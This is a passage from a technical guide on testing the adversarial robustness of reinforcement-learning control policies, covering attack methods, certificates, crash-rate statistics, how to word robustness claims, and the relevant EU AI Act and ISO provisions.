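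If the car's policy tolerates errors of up to 0.70 m and the measured error is 0.30 m, the margin is 0.40 m, twice the 0.20 m of allowances. If the policy tolerated only 0.35 m, the engineer would need to train it on a larger perturbation set or find a better receiver. Schott and colleagues' results for fixed radii suggest that a policy trained exactly to the measured limit may have little margin.

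Such a margin does not protect against a different type of error. The defended policy in the previous section that withstood much larger pixel changes still failed against realistic false images. If the concern is a fault or attack that nobody has measured, adding a plausible version of it to the perturbation set helps more than raising the limits on errors already in the set.

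## Testing the policy and stating what the result covers

The last example relied on a test in which the car's policy tolerated position errors of up to 0.70 m. If that test missed a harmful pattern of 0.25 m errors, the policy has no margin.

A thorough test has six steps. Quick tests and common disturbances come first, so that a policy with a basic weakness fails before anyone spends weeks training attackers or risks damaging a machine.

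| Test | Question | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded sensor error | Does the policy work with the sensors it will have? | Crashes or missed goals with nothing broken and nobody attacking |
| Inject faults | Does the machine cope with a lost, frozen or late reading? | A crash, or no safe stop |
| Attack within measured capability | Can a realistic attacker cause harm? | A sequence of possible false readings that ends in a crash |
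| Increase the size beyond the design limit | How near is the limit to a collapse? | A sharp fall in performance just above the limit |
| Use types of disturbance withheld from training | Does the robustness extend to anything new? | Good results only on the types used in training |
| Run the real machine | Did the simulation leave something out? | Failures that the simulation did not predict |

### From replay to hardware

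The replay should use the held-out runs. The tester adds each run's whole error sequence to the simulated sensor's readings, then repeats the simulation from the same start without the error to exclude failures with another cause. Recorded errors do not change in response to the policy's actions, so a policy can pass the replay and still fail on the real machine.

When a fault starts can matter as much as its type. If a car's position reading freezes for two seconds at 20 m/s, the car travels 40 m on old information. That may be harmless on a straight road but dangerous in a bend, so testers need to try many starting moments. Testing five kinds of fault on each of 17 sensors at 20 starting moments takes 1,700 runs, a modest number for a simulator.

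Two policies with the same score at the design limit can score very differently beyond it, and a test that stops at the limit will miss the difference. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, the paper that introduced RADIAL, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked two policies for the game RoadRunner, both trained for changes of one brightness level. At one level, both scored about 44,000. At three levels, the SA-DQN policy scored about 20,000 and the RADIAL policy about 40,000. At five, the scores were about 3,400 and 24,000.

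The transfer failures described earlier are the reason to withhold some types of disturbance from training. If the designers use the result of a test on a withheld type to improve the policy, they need a new type to test the next version. A withheld type is more useful if it calls for a different response from the types used in training, such as a false gyroscope reading for a drone trained on false positions.

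On hardware, an attack also has to work under physical conditions. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) computed a picture that should make a small camera-guided robot choose its worst action. They printed it, placed it in the robot's view and tried 50 viewing angles. The picture worked 55% of the time directly in front of the robot but only 33% slightly to the left. The printed colours, the camera noise and the picture's exact position all differed from the calculation, although the team had designed the picture to tolerate such differences.

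Performance can also be worse on hardware, for example because of vibration that the simulator leaves out. Since real runs are few, the simulated runs that came closest to failure are good ones to try first on hardware.

### How attacks choose a false reading

An attack is a search for the most harmful false reading, and a poor search makes a policy look better than it is. In the earlier example of a car with a wall on its right, the most harmful reading was "too far left", because it sent the car towards the wall.

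| Attack | False reading it looks for | Choice for the centred car |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None in particular | Any of the three readings |
| Critic attack | The one that describes the worst state | "Too far right" |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | The one that changes the action most | Either false reading |
| Robust Sarsa | The one that triggers the worst action in the true state | "Too far left" |
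| SA-RL and PA-AD | The one that leads to the worst whole run | "Too far left", if the training succeeds |

When the critic attack has only state values to work with, it selects the false reading with the lowest value, even if the policy's response to that reading is safe. In the car example, that reading is "too far right", because a car beside the wall has the lowest value. The car is actually elsewhere, and the policy steers it safely away from the wall. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that this attack did less harm than random noise to one robust Hopper policy. The policy's return was 3,523 without an attack, 3,080 with noise and 3,666 under the critic attack.

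MAD needs only the policy. It searches for the observation that changes the action most, which is the same calculation as the penalty used in training. The search doesn't account for whether the change is harmful, so in the car example it is as likely to steer the car away from the wall as towards it.

Robust Sarsa estimates the harm. The tester runs the finished policy and trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the return after taking action a in state s, by minimising

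[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first term makes each prediction agree with the reward r and the prediction for the next step, as in Sarsa learning. The second term, with weight λ, stops the prediction from changing abruptly when the action changes slightly, because abrupt changes would mislead the search. The attack then searches for the false observation whose action has the lowest predicted return in the true state.

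Including the second term in the attack can change the result. On InvertedPendulum, a conventional policy kept a perfect score of 1,000 under the attack without the term but scored 92 under the attack with it. On Humanoid, the conventional policy scored lower under the attack without the term (716) than under the attack with it (1,036), so testers should try both versions.

Robust Sarsa still treats each step as if the attack would stop afterwards. SA-RL, the learned adversary that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, is rewarded for lowering the return of the whole run, so it can plan ahead. But it has to learn to produce a complete false observation, which is hard when the observation has many parts.

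PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues, splits the attack into two parts. A network called the "director" learns which action to push the policy towards at each step. A gradient search called the "actor" then finds the allowed false observation that pushes the policy furthest towards that action. In a video game, the director only chooses from a short list of actions, while SA-RL has to produce an image with thousands of pixels. In Pong, with a very small limit on the change to each pixel, SA-RL left a conventional policy's score at 20 out of 21, while PA-AD cut it to −21. The actor needs full access to the policy, which a tester normally has.

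### Rankings change with the attack

The table combines results from Zhang and colleagues with those from Sun and colleagues for the same policies and radius. "Penalty" is the training method from 2020.

| Attack | HalfCheetah: conventional | HalfCheetah: penalty | Ant: conventional | Ant: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | 3,632 | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random noise | 5,486 | 3,619 | 5,261 | 4,986 |
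| MAD | 1,836 | 3,624 | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| Robust Sarsa | 489 | 3,283 | 268 | 3,412 |
| SA-RL | −660 | 3,028 | −872 | 2,511 |
| PA-AD | −356 | 2,512 | −2,580 | −1,296 |

The conventional policy is better on both robots under random noise, but the penalty policy is better under each of the four deliberate attacks. Someone who stopped testing at SA-RL, the strongest attack known in early 2021, would have concluded that the penalty kept Ant walking forwards, but PA-AD, introduced a few months later, made it walk backwards within the same radius.

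The ranking of two robust policies can also change with the attack. On Walker2d, a policy trained with the penalty scored 3,808 under the Robust Sarsa attack, while one trained with a learned adversary, memory and a similar penalty scored 3,239. Under the SA-RL attack, the first policy scored 2,908 and the second scored 3,663.

No single attack is always the strongest. SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD to the conventional HalfCheetah policy. In 2026 tests by Andam and colleagues, SA-RL was the most damaging attack on WocaR-RL's HalfCheetah policy, and Robust Sarsa was the most damaging on its Walker2d policy. They used 1,296 versions of PA-AD, 600 of SA-RL and 432 of Robust Sarsa against each policy, while earlier papers used between 30 and 216 attackers. Testing one policy on one robot took about 1,380 processor-hours, or roughly a day on a 64-core machine, which is practical for a policy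 that will control a real vehicle.

### Signs that an attack is too weak

A tester can rarely prove that an attack has found the worst case, but several checks can show that it hasn't:

- The attack does less harm than random noise of the same size, as the critic attack did on Hopper.
- More searching still makes it stronger. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of search steps from 10 to 50 against their best video game policies and found no further loss, which is reassuring.
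- The return rises as the limit grows. In the game Freeway, the RADIAL policy's score rose slightly, from 33.2 without an attack to 33.4 at three brightness levels. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this attack only tries to change the policy's action, and the new action may be just as good.

The attack must also be adaptive, meaning it targets the particular policy and everything that protects it, including filters, detectors and memory. A defence can block a gradient search without making the policy safer. SA-RL is a useful check for this because it needs no gradients. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2020 review of 13 published defences for image classifiers, all of which failed against more advanced attacks.

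The earlier advice to assume that attackers fully know the policy also applies to tests, because attackers who know less can do almost as much harm. In a driving simulator, Pan and colleagues cut a policy's reward from 571 to 6 with full access and to 12 by only querying the policy. The query method needed over 14,000 queries per image, too many to do while driving. But a single pattern computed from the first ten images and added to every later one still cut the reward to 9, while random patterns did no harm.

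### A weak attack and a wrong perturbation set

A weak attack and a wrong perturbation set can both mislead a tester, but they need different fixes. If the MAD attack finds no failure within a car's measured position error, the set may be right but the attack too weak, so the tester should run stronger attacks before passing the policy. If MAD does find a failure, the policy fails the test without further attacks, because a stronger one could only find something worse.

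PA-AD's result in Pong has the opposite problem. The limit on each pixel was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of a brightness level. An 8-bit camera cannot record a change that small, and rounding each pixel to the nearest level would undo it. The policy's collapse therefore matters only if an attacker can alter the image after the rounding. Testing a policy with strong attacks from the wrong set of perturbations can also give false reassurance. The policy may withstand every pixel attack and then fail because the camera has tilted by one degree. Training more attackers within the same set would not reveal either problem, so the tester has to go back to the measurements of the sensor and the attacker.

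Suites such as RoAd-RL and ARB4WM can supply the attack code, but the tester still has to replace their radii with measured limits.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate covers every observation in the set, including those that no attack has tried, so it removes the doubt about whether the search missed a harmful one. For a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value, the calculation bounds each action's value over all of B(s). If the preferred action is always worth at least 9.2 and no other action is ever worth more than 9.0, the policy's choice cannot change. If another action's upper bound is 9.5, the step has no certificate, but the choice may still be safe because the calculated bounds are usually wider than the true ones.

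The action certification rate is the share of steps in the test runs that have such a certificate. A high rate is good evidence but not a guarantee about the run, because one changed action can cause a crash. At a rate of 98%, a run of 1,000 steps has 20 uncertified steps. If three actions are possible at each, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, runs to check.

Oikarinen and colleagues propose a shortcut called greedy worst-case reward. At each uncertified step, the program takes the possible action with the lowest estimated value, so it needs only one run. The result is an estimate because the worst action at one step does not always lead to the worst run. In a small test on Freeway, it agreed with a full search at three of five radii. At the other two, it overestimated the worst-case reward in 3 of 40 runs.

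The two kinds of test can give very different results. A conventionally trained policy for the game BankHeist scored 1,103 under a gradient attack and 0.5 by the greedy measure, at the same radius. The attack may have missed the worst case, and the greedy measure may have included actions that no allowed image could cause. The true worst case could be almost anywhere between the two scores, so a report should give both. A low certification rate is just as ambiguous, since one of Zhang and colleagues' Pong policies had no certified actions and still won every point under attack.

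A valid proof also covers only the perturbations in its set. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on Pong, the SA-DQN policy had a certificate for every action under perturbations of one brightness level, while the RADIAL policy had one for only 89% of actions. Under perturbations of five levels, SA-DQN scored −19.75 and RADIAL still scored a perfect 21. The certificates also apply only to the states in the tested runs. A new starting position leads to new states, which need their own calculation. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defence" for this reason, and warn that such terms can sound very convincing to non-experts.

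When a policy outputs continuous commands, the proof usually bounds how much the command can change. It might show that a false reading cannot change a car's sideways speed by more than 0.1 m/s. Whether the car stays in its lane depends on how long the error lasts and how the car responds, which the proof does not cover.

Some certificates do cover the return. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies for this purpose, with noise added to every observation and a budget for the total disturbance over the run, as in the method by Kumar and colleagues described earlier. The guarantee belongs to the policy with the noise, so it is void if the engineer removes the noise before deployment. It also rests on sampled runs. To allow for chance, the calculation raises the measured failure rate by

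√( ln(2/α) / 2m )

where m is the number of runs and 1 − α is the confidence. In the earlier example, a policy that failed in 1% of runs without an attack had a guaranteed success rate of 91% when the attacker's budget equalled the standard deviation of the noise. With 95% confidence, the guarantee is only 84% if the 1% comes from 10,000 runs and 73% if it comes from 1,000.

A policy with a sound guarantee on its average return can still have a few disastrous runs. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* therefore certifies the exponential utility of the return, a measure that can give bad runs extra weight. This is closer to what a safety requirement needs, but it is not a limit on the crash rate.

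### How much a clean test proves

If a policy crashes with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest crash rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a crash | Crash rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

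For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. Zhang and colleagues used 50 runs for each attack in both papers. With that many runs, the upper limit on the crash rate is about 6% if there are no crashes and 9% if there is one.

These limits apply only to runs drawn from the same conditions as the test. If 10 of the 50 runs took place at dusk, the limit for dusk alone is 26%. Fifty runs on one afternoon share the same weather, sensor and perhaps bias, so they may amount to only a few independent tests. Fifty clean runs in ordinary traffic give no limit for runs with a spoofer.

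A thousand runs against one trained attacker measure the policy's performance against that attacker very precisely but give no information about its performance against a better one. As with coverage, there is no general percentage for attacks, so the number and variety of attackers matter more than the number of runs against each.

Repeated testing also weakens the result. A policy with a true crash rate of 6% has about a 5% chance of completing 50 runs without a crash. If a company tests ten such policies, there is a 37% chance that at least one passes. The policy it selects needs a new set of runs.

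### What to count

The main measure should be an outcome for the whole machine, such as a collision, a lane departure, a missed goal or a safe stop. Changed actions help in finding the cause of a failure but can be a poor measure of its severity. In the Freeway tests described earlier, rotating the image by 1° changed more of the defended policy's actions than the SHIFT-O attack did, but lowered its score less. Pan and colleagues' 55% is also a rate of wrong actions, and a robot that turns the wrong way once may still avoid the wall.

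Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean return, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This makes comparisons between training methods less sensitive to unusual runs. However, the measure is unsuitable for a safety requirement, because a robot could fall in one run out of five without affecting the result.

Outcomes such as collisions and completed trips also need separate counts. A car that stops whenever its position looks doubtful may never hit anything and never arrive. Reporting only one of these counts would hide either its failure to arrive or its lack of collisions.

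### Rewriting "robust at ε = 0.05"

An accurate report of a standard Walker2d test needs more detail than "robust at ε = 0.05". For the best policy from Andam and colleagues, it might read: "In simulation, the interquartile mean return was 5,585 without an attack and at least 4,644 against each of 2,328 trained attackers. The attackers could change all 17 readings at every step, each by up to 0.05 of its standard deviation." This describes the benchmark result fairly, but it cannot support a decision about a real robot because it doesn't include physical units, the share of real sensor errors covered or the number of falls.

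A claim about a car could look like this, with invented results:

> The tests used receiver model A and software version 4.2 on freeways, by day and at dusk. In simulation, the car stayed in its lane with sideways position errors of up to 0.50 m, whether the error was constant or changed at every step. Errors stayed within this limit throughout at least 95% of runs, with 95% confidence. The car also stayed in its lane or stopped safely when a spoofer shifted the position by up to 20 m, at no more than 0.33 m/s and for up to three minutes. None of 500 trained attackers, all with full knowledge of the policy and its filters, caused a lane departure in either test. On the road, the car completed 300 runs without an attack and never left its lane, so the departure rate in these conditions is below 1% per run, with 95% confidence. The tests did not cover jamming, attacks on the camera, or snow.

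The claim gives a percentage for ordinary driving, but for spoofing it gives the attacker's limits and the number of attackers instead. Its last sentence is easy to leave out, but is probably the most useful to a reader who has to decide where the car may drive. The claim also needs a date, like the entries in a threat model.

### What the law and the road-vehicle standard ask

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that come from their surroundings, and must resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including inputs designed to make a model fail. The article sets no norm, radius or crash rate. Article 13 bears more directly on how to word a robustness claim, because it requires the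 instructions for use to give the level of robustness for which the provider has tested the system and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Stating only "robust at ε = 0.05" would be hard to defend as meeting that requirement.

The Act originally set a starting date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider should check which date now applies to its product. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds provisions on AI safety components to those rules.

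For cars, the closest standard is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't capable enough, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. It divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The developers must show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous situations is acceptably low. They set and justify their own targets for this, so the sampling limits above apply to their evidence.

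Tests with replayed sensor errors and withheld types of disturbance fit ISO 21448 well. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. A car maker could therefore follow ISO 21448 carefully and still have no evidence of how its policy handles a frozen reading or a spoofed position.
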